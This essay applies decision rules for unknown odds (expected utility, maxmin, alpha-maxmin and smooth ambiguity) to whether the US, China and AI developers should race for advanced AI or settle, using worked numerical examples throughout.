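# Racing or settling over advanced AI: how the degree of ambiguity aversion changes the choice

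## The choice between racing and settling when the odds are unknown

The United States and China, and the leading AI companies in both countries, are competing to build AI systems that far exceed human performance at most economically valuable work. Each state or company has two broad options. It can race, trying to reach advanced AI first and accepting that it may fail, or it can settle, joining an agreement that restrains the race and gives each party a share of the benefits. Settling gives up the chance of dominance for a more dependable outcome. Whether settling is the better choice depends partly on the odds that a race would succeed, which nobody knows.

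Decision theory, the formal study of choice, offers more than one rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. Under the standard rule, the decision maker averages over the possible odds. Under another, the decision maker judges each option by the least favourable odds they take seriously. Other rules fall between these two. Two governments with the same goals and the same intelligence reports could therefore choose differently because one is more averse to not knowing the odds.

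Settlements exist so far mainly as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them, and people would keep access to current AI. Official talks were at a much earlier stage in 2026. Ahead of a US–China dialogue on AI planned for that September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to explore slowing frontier development in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

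### Why half can be worth nearly as much as nine-tenths

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI strategy, argued in a 2018 talk and later at more length in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that a party can gain almost as much by settling as by winning a race. In his example, two parties first divide a fixed stock of resources, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Advanced AI then expands the stock a thousandfold. Drexler measures utility, meaning how much a party values an outcome, by the logarithm of its resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. Relative to where the parties stand today, ending up with 90% of the new total is only a little better than ending up with 50%.

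Drexler makes the point with diagrams, but a short calculation also illustrates it. Suppose each party starts with half of a stock of 1, and utility is the natural logarithm of a party's holding divided by its starting holding, so the status quo has a utility of 0. If the stock grows a thousandfold, half of it is 500, which is 1,000 times the starting holding and has a utility of ln 1000, or about 6.91. Nine-tenths is 900, which is 1,800 times the starting holding and has a utility of ln 1800, or about 7.50. Half is therefore worth about 92% as much as nine-tenths. If the stock grows by only 50%, the utilities are about 0.41 and 0.99, and half is worth about 41% as much as nine-tenths.

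The absolute gap between the two shares is the same in both cases (ln 1.8, or about 0.59). Growth makes the gap small only relative to what both shares have gained since the start. That is the right comparison for a party deciding whether to gamble if failure would return it to the status quo. Such a party would need a better than 92% chance of winning nine-tenths for racing to beat a guaranteed half.

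Suppose the loser of a race still gets a tenth of the enlarged total. Settling for half then gives five times the loser's share, and winning nine-tenths gives nine times, so the required chance of success falls to ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%. The growth factor drops out because the loser's share grows too. Abundance therefore strengthens the case for settling only to the extent that a failed race would forfeit it. Drexler expects that it might, and counts global destruction among the possible costs of conflict. The payoffs in his *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) reflect this: +95 for each side if both cooperate, +100 for a lone winner, −100 for the loser, and "±100?" for both if both seek domination. If a race is treated as a gamble between +100 and −100, it would need a 97.5% chance of success to match the +95.

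These figures leave out things that states plainly care about. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", and that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". A rival can also turn its share of the resources into weapons. Drexler answers that AI could make defence dominant, but each side's share is guaranteed only if that is true. A government that doubts it, or that cares mostly about rank, could reasonably consider a settlement worth well below 92% of victory.

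### Risk and ambiguity

A break-even figure such as 92% or 73% helps only a decision maker who can tell whether the real odds are above or below it. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no party can have justified confidence of winning. Research is secret and follows many lines at once, new algorithms keep upsetting predictions based on computing power, and AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Neither side knows what the other has stolen, either. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into critical US infrastructure that went undetected for years until 2023. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later synthesis, adds that these unknowns will probably persist until it is too late to change course.

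Drexler thinks all this creates pressure to cooperate. That may be right, but it needs another premise, because not knowing the odds counts against a gamble under some decision rules and makes no difference under others. The reason is easiest to see in an example with coloured balls.

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, and of ambiguity when it is uncertain which probabilities are right. The term "ambiguity" comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the reader chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

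| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III, but no assignment of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black. Bets III and IV are the same two bets with a $100 prize added for yellow, so anyone who prefers I should also prefer III. Both popular choices offer a known chance of winning. People avoid the bet on black even though, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) note in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, the midpoint of its possible chances of winning is exactly one third, the known chance for red, and nothing suggests that the urn is skewed toward or away from black.

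People disagree about whether these choices are a mistake. Ellsberg found that some sophisticated people kept to their choices after thinking them over, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms. The standard objection, which Machina and Siniscalchi trace to Howard Raiffa, uses a coin. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably also prefer a coin flip between I and IV to a coin flip between II and III. But each coin flip wins $100 with a probability of exactly one half, whatever the ball's colour, so there is no reason to prefer either. K. R. W. Brewer replied in the same period that the comparison has force only if the chooser is free to bet on either an event or its complement. A state considering a race lacks that freedom, because no one offers it a bet on losing. That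 weakens Raiffa's objection here, though it does not show that aversion to ambiguity is wise.

Ellsberg argued that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of information, so it can be high even when information is plentiful but conflicting. His examples of ambiguous matters include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. An AI race involves both, and expert estimates of AI risk differ widely.

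### Expected utility and maxmin

A prior is one possible assignment of probabilities to outcomes. In Ellsberg's urn, "20 black balls and 40 yellow" gives one prior and "50 black and 10 yellow" gives another. The two rules differ in how they use a set of priors.

Expected utility averages over them. The decision maker gives each prior P a weight μ(P), with the weights adding up to 1, works out the expected utility of an option f under each prior, and takes the weighted average:

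V(f) = Σ μ(P) × E[u(f) | P]

An average of priors is also a prior, so the calculation reduces to a single set of probabilities. Spreading the priors further apart doesn't change the result as long as their average stays the same. In the urn example, someone with no reason to favour black or yellow assigns each colour a probability of one third and is indifferent between I and II.

The other rule, maxmin expected utility, is the subject of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The decision maker has a set C of priors, values each option at its lowest expected utility over that set, and picks the option with the highest such value:

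V(f) = min { E[u(f) | P] : P in C }

This reproduces the popular choices of bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. If C contains every possible mix of balls, the chance of winning under each bet's worst prior is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences, most of them shared with expected utility. The two distinctive conditions are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant option. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any option, which rules out a taste for hedging. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Preferences meet all the conditions exactly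 when some closed, convex set C and some utility function represent them in the maxmin form.

Maxmin judges each option by the worst probabilities for it in C. People sometimes confuse this with judging an option by its worst outcome, which is much more pessimistic. Every bet on Ellsberg's urn has the same worst outcome, $0, so, as Ellsberg noticed, someone who looked only at worst outcomes would be indifferent among all four. C is the set of probabilities that would explain the decision maker's choices, and it may be much narrower than the set of all imaginable odds.

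### A worked example

Suppose a state assigns a utility of 1 to a successful race, 0 to a race that ends in defeat or catastrophe, and 0.6 to a certain settlement. It thinks its chance p of winning a race lies between 0.5 and 0.9, centred on 0.7, so the size of the ambiguity, delta (half the width of the range), is 0.2. These numbers are illustrative. The settlement's value is deliberately well below Drexler's figures, as it might be for a state that cares about rank or doubts its rival's good faith.

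For any given p, racing has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the state weights the range evenly around its centre, racing has an expected utility of 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 from settling, so the state races. Under maxmin, with the whole range as the set of priors, racing is worth only 0.5, so the state settles.

The general condition takes only a few more lines. Write m for the central estimate and s for the value of the settlement. Expected utility favours racing when m > s. Maxmin favours racing when m − delta > s. The lowest value in a range can't exceed its centre, so whenever maxmin favours racing over a certain settlement, expected utility does too. The only possible disagreement is that expected utility favours racing while maxmin favours settling, and that requires

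0 < m − s < delta

The central estimate must exceed the settlement's value, but by less than delta. Here it does so by 0.1, and delta is 0.2. The results for some other ranges, with the settlement still at 0.6, are as follows.

| Range for p | Centre | Delta | Expected utility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.05 | race (0.70) | race (0.65) |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.10 | race (0.70) | indifferent (0.60) |
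| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.20 | race (0.70) | settle (0.50) |
| 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | settle (0.55) | settle (0.35) |

High ambiguity alone does not make the choice of rule important. In the last row, delta is as large as in the row above, but the rules lead to the same decision. They would also do so if the settlement were worth 0.92, as in the calculation from Drexler's case, because then even the most favourable odds in the example, 0.9, would not justify a race.

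### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a state can settle on its own, but its rival must also agree and then comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. For some parameter values, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races. For others, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard, seeing a small chance of overtaking, races. A state's odds of success also depend on its rival's choice, so a fixed range for p is a simplification.

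A developer can also race more slowly, doing more safety testing and accepting a somewhat lower chance of finishing first. Roussel and colleagues allow only two levels of safety, one for pausing and one for racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They argue that this two-level choice is closer to how governments decide. The running example is even cruder because it has no separate measure of safety.

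Correcting the last omission could reverse the choice that expected utility favours. Roussel and colleagues distinguish a safe loss, in which the rival wins but the loser survives and may share in the benefits, from a catastrophe that ruins both sides and may do more harm than victory would do good. The example gives both a value of 0. Suppose instead that the central 0.3 chance of failure consists of a 0.2 chance of a safe loss worth 0.3 and a 0.1 chance of a catastrophe worth −2. The race is then worth 0.7 + 0.06 − 0.2 = 0.56, and expected utility favours settling too. If the catastrophe is worth −1, the race is worth 0.66 and expected utility again favours racing.

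## Alpha-maxmin: weighing the worst case against the best

Maxmin gives no weight to the favourable end of a range. In the running example, where the range is 0.5 to 0.9, it values the race at 0.5, and would even if the range ended at 0.51. Someone can dislike ambiguity and still give the best case some weight. Alpha-maxmin represents such preferences by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

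### From outcomes to odds

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the mixture in 1951 for choices in which the decision maker knows nothing about the probabilities. He scored each option by its worst and best outcomes alone, with a weight of α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, present this as a pricing problem. An investor knows only that a gain will fall between two amounts, and must set a single price for it. The higher α is, the closer that price is to the lower amount.

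The race's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and its best has a utility of 1, so Hurwicz's original rule values it at 1 − α. A state would then prefer a settlement worth 0.6 whenever α is above 0.4, and no intelligence about the odds could change its mind. Later versions keep the weights but put them on expected utilities over a set C of priors:

V(f) = α × min { E[u(f) | P] : P in C } + (1 − α) × max { E[u(f) | P] : P in C }

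Setting α to 1 gives maxmin, and setting it to 0 gives maxmax, the fully optimistic rule. Some authors use α to weight the best case instead of the worst, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a reported value.

*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, derives this version from conditions on preferences. It replaces Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, which requires people to welcome hedges, with indifference between any two options whose possible expected utilities span the same range. It keeps their other conditions, including certainty-independence.

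The reason for keeping the weights constant is less obvious. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post on the rule's history, describes how Hurwicz characterised the family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. He and Kenneth Arrow improved the result in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (published online by Cambridge University Press in 2011). The family includes rules whose weights shift with the gap between the two cases, so a state using such a rule might grow more cautious as the gap widens.

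Certainty-independence excludes those rules. It implies that adding a constant to all of an option's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and multiplying them by a positive number multiplies its value by that number. An option whose expected utility runs from a to b is therefore worth a + (b − a)k, where k is the value of an option that runs from 0 to 1. Writing 1 − α for k gives αa + (1 − α)b, the formula above.

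### The switching point

In the example, the race's expected utility runs from 0.7 − delta to 0.7 + delta. Its value under alpha-maxmin is

α(0.7 − delta) + (1 − α)(0.7 + delta) = 0.7 + (1 − 2α) × delta

Setting this equal to the settlement's 0.6 gives the switching point:

α = 1/2 + (0.7 − 0.6) / (2 × delta)

A state with a higher α settles, and one with a lower α races. The table applies the formula to ranges centred on 0.7. These figures are illustrative, like all the calculations for the example.

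| Delta | Range for p | Value of racing if α = 0.75 | Switching point for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.675 | none: every state races |
| 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.65 | none: indifferent at α = 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A range centred on 0.7 can't have a delta above 0.3, because its upper end would exceed 1. So a state with α below two-thirds races however uncertain the odds are. A state settles only if it gives the worst odds more than twice the weight it gives the best. Laboratory experiments can test whether people are usually that pessimistic.

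Widening the range evenly lowers the worst case and raises the best case by the same amount. At α = 1/2 the two changes cancel, and the race is still worth 0.7. Extra ambiguity favours settling when α is above 1/2, because the worst case gets more weight, and favours racing when α is below 1/2. The value at α = 1/2 matches expected utility here only because the state's average estimate is at the midpoint of its range. If the average were 0.75 and the range were still 0.5 to 0.9, the race would be worth 0.75 under expected utility but still 0.7 under alpha-maxmin.

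Ambiguity can also grow unevenly. If rumours of a breakthrough lift the top of the range from 0.9 to 1.0 and leave the bottom at 0.5, the value of racing rises from 0.60 to 0.625 for a state with α = 0.75. The state was indifferent between racing and settling, and now it races even though it is less sure of the odds.

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in public safety in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*. In their model, a planner divides earthquake protection among several buildings without knowing how correlated their collapses are. Fully protecting two buildings out of three makes the number of collapses certain, while protecting all three equally leaves its distribution unknown. They proved that a planner will always favour the allocation with the smaller set of possible distributions only if α = 1 or the planner is risk-averse. Mild pessimism alone is not enough,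 because a larger set can also contain a better best case.

### Optimists who race

If the settlement's value rises to 0.75 and the race's range stays at 0.5 to 0.9, expected utility now favours settling, since the race is worth 0.7. But a state with α = 0.25 races, because it values the race at 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.80. The switching point is 1/2 + (0.7 − 0.75) / 0.4 = 0.375, so any state with α below that races.

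When the settlement is worth more than the central estimate, wider ambiguity raises the switching point, from 0.25 when delta is 0.1 to about 0.42 when delta is 0.3. Drexler's view that unknowable odds create pressure to cooperate therefore fails for an optimistic decision maker, who finds the race attractive partly because the unknown odds might be very good.

This complicates the case for sharing intelligence. If better information narrowed the range to between 0.65 and 0.75, the race would be worth 0.725 to the optimist, who would accept the settlement at 0.75. But for a pessimist with α = 0.9, the same information would raise the value of racing from 0.54 to 0.66, enough to make them abandon a settlement worth 0.6.

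It is an open question whether any state or AI company is optimistic in this sense. Ghirardato and colleagues mention experiments, associated with the competence hypothesis in psychology, in which people sought ambiguity. A developer with great confidence in its own researchers could plausibly do the same, but its confidence might also mean that it has a higher central estimate, which is different from having a low α.

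### Pessimism or wide ambiguity?

Similarly, an observer who sees a state settle can't tell whether it is very pessimistic or sees very wide ambiguity. Suppose State A has α = 0.75 and puts its odds in the race between 0.5 and 0.9, while State B has α = 1 and puts its odds between 0.6 and 0.8. State A values the race at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. State B counts only its worst odds, so it also values the race at 0.6. Both would therefore accept a settlement worth 0.62.

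When there are only two outcomes, observing more of a state's choices doesn't separate α from delta, which is half the width of the state's range of probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the race fails. State A thinks the chance of failure lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and State B thinks it lies between 0.2 and 0.4, but both value the bet at 0.2. Their choices reveal only the midpoint of the range and the product (2α − 1) × delta, which are 0.3 and 0.1 for both states.

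Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, identified which combinations of α and C produce the same preferences in general. When α is above 1/2, a larger C can exactly offset a lower α. Choices still normally reveal whether α is above or below 1/2. Lorenz Hartmann showed in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021) that the values of α that fit a given set of preferences form a closed interval. For states A and B, the interval runs from two-thirds to 1. At two-thirds, the range for p is 0.4 to 1.0, which can't widen further because p can't exceed 1.

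Ghirardato and colleagues showed that α can be used to compare how averse decision makers are to ambiguity when they have the same set of priors. When the sets differ, the comparison can mislead. A state with α = 0.9 and a range of 0.65 to 0.75 values the race at 0.66, so it would race rather than accept the settlement at 0.62. State A settles, even though its lower α would usually be read as less pessimistic.

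The distinction matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose both states learn that the chance of winning is at least 0.6. State A discards the lower odds, which narrows its range to between 0.6 and 0.9. It now values the race at 0.675, so it leaves the settlement. State B had already excluded those lower odds, so it stays in the settlement.

Frick and colleagues found that ordinary Bayesian updating has the same problem. Two descriptions that fit a decision maker's present choices equally well can imply different choices after the same news. In the example, suppose every prior divides the chance of failure equally between a safe defeat and a catastrophe, both worth 0, and evidence then rules out the catastrophe. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule changes p to 2p / (1 + p). State A's range becomes roughly 0.67 to 0.95 and State B's becomes 0.75 to 0.89. If neither changes its α, State A values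 the race at about 0.737 and State B at 0.75. Offered a settlement worth 0.74, State A would settle and State B would race, even though their earlier choices were identical.

### What the axioms can pin down

Ghirardato and colleagues hoped to infer the set C from a person's choices, and so separate the ambiguity the person perceives from their attitude toward it. By their definition, a person unambiguously prefers one option to another if they still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. C is then the set of priors consistent with every such preference.

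Eichberger and colleagues identified a serious limitation of this idea in 2011. If the number of possible states of the world is finite, the method allows only α = 0, α = 1 or a single prior. States A and B show how this happens. They make the same choices, so any method that uses only choices must describe them in the same way. This one gives both a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and an α of 1, which loses State A's more moderate weighting.

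Hartmann's *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (2023) gave the first axioms that cover every value of α except 1/2 without restricting the form of the set. They concern pairs of options that hedge each other perfectly, such as a bet that the race succeeds and an equal bet that it fails. One axiom is a weaker form of uncertainty aversion, and the other is a stronger form of the requirement that an option with better outcomes in every state be preferred.

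Once α is fixed, C is unique. In the example, an observer who knows α can recover the lowest chance of success from the values of the two bets, which are 0.6 and 0.2:

lowest p = [α × 0.6 − (1 − α) × (1 − 0.2)] / (2α − 1)

If α = 0.75, the answer is 0.5, as for State A. If α = 1, it is 0.6, as for State B. At α = 1/2 the denominator is zero and the method fails, because the two bets would be worth 0.7 and 0.3 however wide the range was. Hartmann's theorem identifies the set that goes with each α, but an observer still needs another way to find α.

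Frick and colleagues identify both the range of odds and α by adding a second kind of evidence to the choices people make when they have to choose. They also consider which comparisons people find uncontroversial, meaning that one option is better under every prior in C. Suppose the settlement is worth only 0.55. Both states would race if they had to decide. State B would have no doubts, because even its worst odds are 0.6, but State A would, because its range includes odds of 0.5, which would favour settling. The settlement values at which a state's doubts begin and end give its range, and its forced choices then give α.

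Experimenters could detect such doubts by offering the right to revise a choice later for a small fee, which only someone with doubts would pay. This is harder with a negotiating government, which may exaggerate its doubts about racing to seem cooperative or hide them to get better terms.

The main condition in Frick and colleagues' theorem is that a person must choose an option that does at least as well as the alternative in both the worst case and the best. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes ranking one option above another only when the optimistic and pessimistic evaluations agree. If racing is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, this rule would leave it unranked against a settlement worth 0.6, whereas alpha-maxmin ranks the two by using alpha to weight the worst case against the best.

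*Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach, in which the same kind of uncertain event repeats indefinitely. Bets on the long-run frequency of an outcome then reveal which probabilities matter to the decision maker. This would suit a long series of draws from Ellsberg's urn, but it is hard to apply to a race for advanced AI, which has no long-run frequency of success to bet on.

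### The odds in between

Even if an observer could measure α and C perfectly, alpha-maxmin would still give no weight to anything between the two extremes. Suppose two states each consult ten analysts. In the first state, nine analysts put the chance of winning at 0.9 and one puts it at 0.5. In the second, nine say 0.5 and one says 0.9. The average estimates are 0.86 and 0.54, so under expected utility with equal weights, the first state would race and the second would accept a settlement worth 0.6. But if both states take 0.5 to 0.9 as their range and have the same α, alpha-maxmin treats them alike.

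The rule is also very sensitive to outliers. Suppose a state with α = 0.6 has ten analysts whose estimates range from 0.5 to 0.9 and average 0.7. It values racing at 0.66, so it races. If an eleventh analyst gives an estimate of 0.2, the average falls only to about 0.65, but the alpha-maxmin value of racing falls to 0.48 and the state settles.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a companion to the blog post on Hurwicz's rule, objects that the original version considers only the best and worst outcomes. It rejects the axioms Hurwicz used to justify this and proposes giving every case a weight according to its rank from worst to best. The same weighting can be applied to odds. Suppose the candidate odds are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a state puts a weight of 0.4 on the worst, 0.1 on the best and spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over the other three. The race is worth 0.20 + 0.35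 + 0.09 = 0.64, so the state races. Alpha-maxmin with the same four-to-one ratio between worst and best has α = 0.8 and values the race at 0.58, so the state settles.

Weighting candidate distributions by rank still ignores how plausible each one is. A practical reason to accept this, which Blanchet and colleagues give for choosing alpha-maxmin, is that the method needs only the set of possible distributions and no judgement about how likely or credible each one is. A government may have little else to work with if its advisers agree on the range of possibilities but not on how likely each one is.

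The state still has to decide where its range of odds ends, and a small change to the range can reverse its choice. With α = 0.8 and a range of 0.5 to 0.9, racing is worth 0.58, so the state settles for 0.6. If it drops odds below 0.55 as too implausible, racing is worth 0.62, so it races.

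## Smooth ambiguity: weighing every possible set of odds

Alpha-maxmin uses only the highest and lowest estimates of the odds. A rule that uses all the estimates has to weight each one, as expected utility does. To differ from expected utility, it must also represent a dislike of not knowing which estimate is right. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a rule that does both in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), first circulated as a working paper in 2002.

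### Averaging twice

The decision maker starts with a set of priors and weights μ on them that add up to 1. They work out an option's expected utility under each prior, apply an increasing function φ to each result, and then average using μ:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ( E[u(f) | P] )

If φ is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as it rises, a fall in expected utility lowers φ by more than an equal rise increases it. Suppose the state in the running example puts half its weight on odds of 0.5 and half on 0.9, and φ is the square root. The two square roots are about 0.707 and 0.949, and their average is 0.828. This is the square root of 0.685, so the race is worth as much to the state as a sure utility of 0.685, compared with 0.7 under expected utility.

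Klibanoff and colleagues derived the formula from three assumptions. First, people follow expected utility, with a utility function u, for lotteries with known probabilities. Second, they also follow expected utility when they bet on which prior is right, though perhaps with a different utility function, v. Third, for each prior, there is a sure amount they would accept in place of an option if they knew that prior was right, and they value the option like a bet on the priors that pays those amounts. φ then measures how much more sharply v curves than u.

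So an ambiguity-averse person is more cautious about which prior is right than about an ordinary lottery. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed. The manager might guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but treat that guess more warily than a 20% chance in a lottery because it is based on less information.

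### Beliefs and attitude

In this model, μ describes what the decision maker believes and φ describes how they feel about not knowing. Maxmin uses the single set C to represent both. If a state's C runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the state may have poor intelligence, or it may have good intelligence and a cautious leader. In the smooth model, better intelligence changes μ and a bolder leader changes φ, so an analyst can vary one and hold the other fixed.

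Klibanoff and colleagues call person A more ambiguity averse than person B if B prefers an option to a sure outcome whenever A does. They proved that, when the two share the same utility function and the same μ, this holds exactly when A's φ is an increasing concave function h of B's. To see why a concave h makes A more ambiguity averse, suppose c is the sure utility that B finds as good as the race. Then φ_B(c) is the average of φ_B over the priors. Because h is concave, applying it before averaging gives no more than applying it afterwards, so the race is worth at most c to A.

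If a state must either race or settle, making φ more concave can therefore move it from racing to settling but never the other way. When a state can choose how much to stake on the race, more ambiguity aversion does not always reduce the stake. It does reduce exposure in one of Klibanoff and colleagues' examples, where an investor divides a dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. As their measure of ambiguity aversion rises from 0 to 200, the optimal share in the safe asset rises from 13% to 68%.

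### The switching point

The calculations here, which are again illustrative, use an exponential φ:

φ(x) = −(1/θ) × e^(−θx)

A larger θ makes φ more concave. Klibanoff and colleagues proved that only the exponential and linear forms always preserve the ranking of two options when the same utility is added to every outcome of both. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) studies some other forms, under which ambiguity aversion fades as the stakes grow.

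With equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9, the average of φ is

−(1/θ) × e^(−0.7θ) × [e^(0.2θ) + e^(−0.2θ)] / 2

The last factor is the hyperbolic cosine of 0.2θ, written cosh(0.2θ). Finding the sure utility with the same φ gives the value of the race:

0.7 − ln cosh(0.2θ) / θ

This equals the settlement's 0.6 when θ is about 6.1. A state with a higher θ settles, and one with a lower θ races.

To get a sense of how cautious a θ of 6.1 is, suppose a state thinks victory is either certain or impossible and gives each possibility half its weight. Expected utility would value the race at 0.5. A state with θ = 6.1 would value it at only about 0.11. In the running example, the same state would count a small improvement in its expected utility under the bad odds about 11 times as heavily as an equal improvement under the good odds. (These numbers assume utilities between 0 and 1, since θ depends on the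 scale.)

The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of ambiguity, with half the weight at each end of the range. The last column uses a common approximation, which subtracts θ/2 times the variance of the priors' expected utilities. *Alpha as ambiguity* (Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2013) extended the standard approximation for risk to the smooth model in this way. Here the variance is delta², so the approximate switching point is 0.2 / delta².

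| Delta | Odds, equally weighted | Switching point for θ | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 and 0.75 | none: every state races | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.80 | none: every state races | 20 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 and 0.85 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 and 1.00 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The approximation works well only when θ times delta is small. With delta at 0.1, even the worse odds make the race worth as much as the settlement, so no amount of ambiguity aversion justifies settling. Yet the approximation implies that the state should settle once θ exceeds 20. At θ = 50 it values the race at 0.45, less than the race is worth under either prior.

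A negative θ makes φ convex and describes someone who likes ambiguity. If the settlement is worth 0.75, a state with half its weight on each of 0.5 and 0.9 would settle under expected utility, but it races if its θ is below about −2.6.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose new intelligence reports lead the state to put 20% of its weight on odds of 0.5 and 80% on odds of 0.75. The average is still 0.7 and the worst case is still 0.5, so the valuations under expected utility and maxmin stay the same. But the switching point for θ rises from 6.1 to about 15.2, because the state now considers odds of 0.5 much less likely to be correct.

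The same news makes racing more attractive to a state that follows the smooth model but less attractive to one that follows alpha-maxmin. With α = 0.75, the alpha-maxmin value of the race falls from 0.60 to about 0.56 because the best case has dropped from 0.9 to 0.75.

The table compares these weights with two others that have the same average.

| Weights on the odds | Variance | Switching point for θ | Approximation |
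|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on 0.5, 50% on 0.9 | 0.040 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 20% on 0.5, 80% on 0.75 | 0.010 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.013 | 21.5 | 15 |
| 10% on 0.5, 80% on 0.7, 10% on 0.9 | 0.008 | 22.1 | 25 |

Putting half the weight at each end spreads it as widely as possible for a range of 0.5 to 0.9 and an average of 0.7, so it gives the lowest possible switching point. A state that gives any weight to the middle of the range will settle only if its θ is above 6.1, and one that spreads its weight evenly needs a θ more than three times that.

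The approximation also puts two of the cases in the wrong order. Settling takes a higher θ under the even spread than under the 20–80 split, but the approximation implies the opposite because the even spread has a higher variance. The even spread takes a higher θ because it puts less weight near 0.5, and a strongly concave φ penalises the lowest odds most.

Klibanoff and colleagues used a similar comparison to criticise alpha-maxmin. In their example, one option has an expected utility of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 or 3.4, depending on which of four priors is right. The other has 1.6 under two of the priors and 3.4 under the other two. Alpha-maxmin ranks the two options equally for every α. Under the smooth model with equal weights on the priors, anyone averse to ambiguity prefers the first option because its expected utility varies less.

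Weights also let the state distinguish the two groups of ten analysts that alpha-maxmin treated alike. If the state weights the analysts equally, and nine put the odds at 0.9 and one at 0.5, it races unless θ exceeds about 23. If nine say 0.5 and one says 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the state settles even when θ is 0.

Outliers are still a problem, but a more manageable one, because the state can give them less weight. Suppose ten analysts divide evenly among odds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a switching point of about 12.9. If an eleventh analyst says 0.2 and the state weights all eleven equally, the switching point falls to about 2.5. If the state instead decides that the eleventh is probably wrong, and puts a weight of 1% on 0.2 and spreads the rest over the original ten, the switching point is about 7.7.

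### From expected utility to maxmin

If φ is linear, averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. The decision maker then cares only about the average prior, and the smooth model becomes expected utility. With an exponential φ, this happens as θ approaches 0.

Klibanoff and colleagues also proved that as ambiguity aversion grows without bound, the ranking of options approaches maxmin, where C is the set of priors that μ gives weight to. With equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9, the race is worth 0.68 when θ is 1, 0.57 when it is 10 and 0.51 when it is 100.

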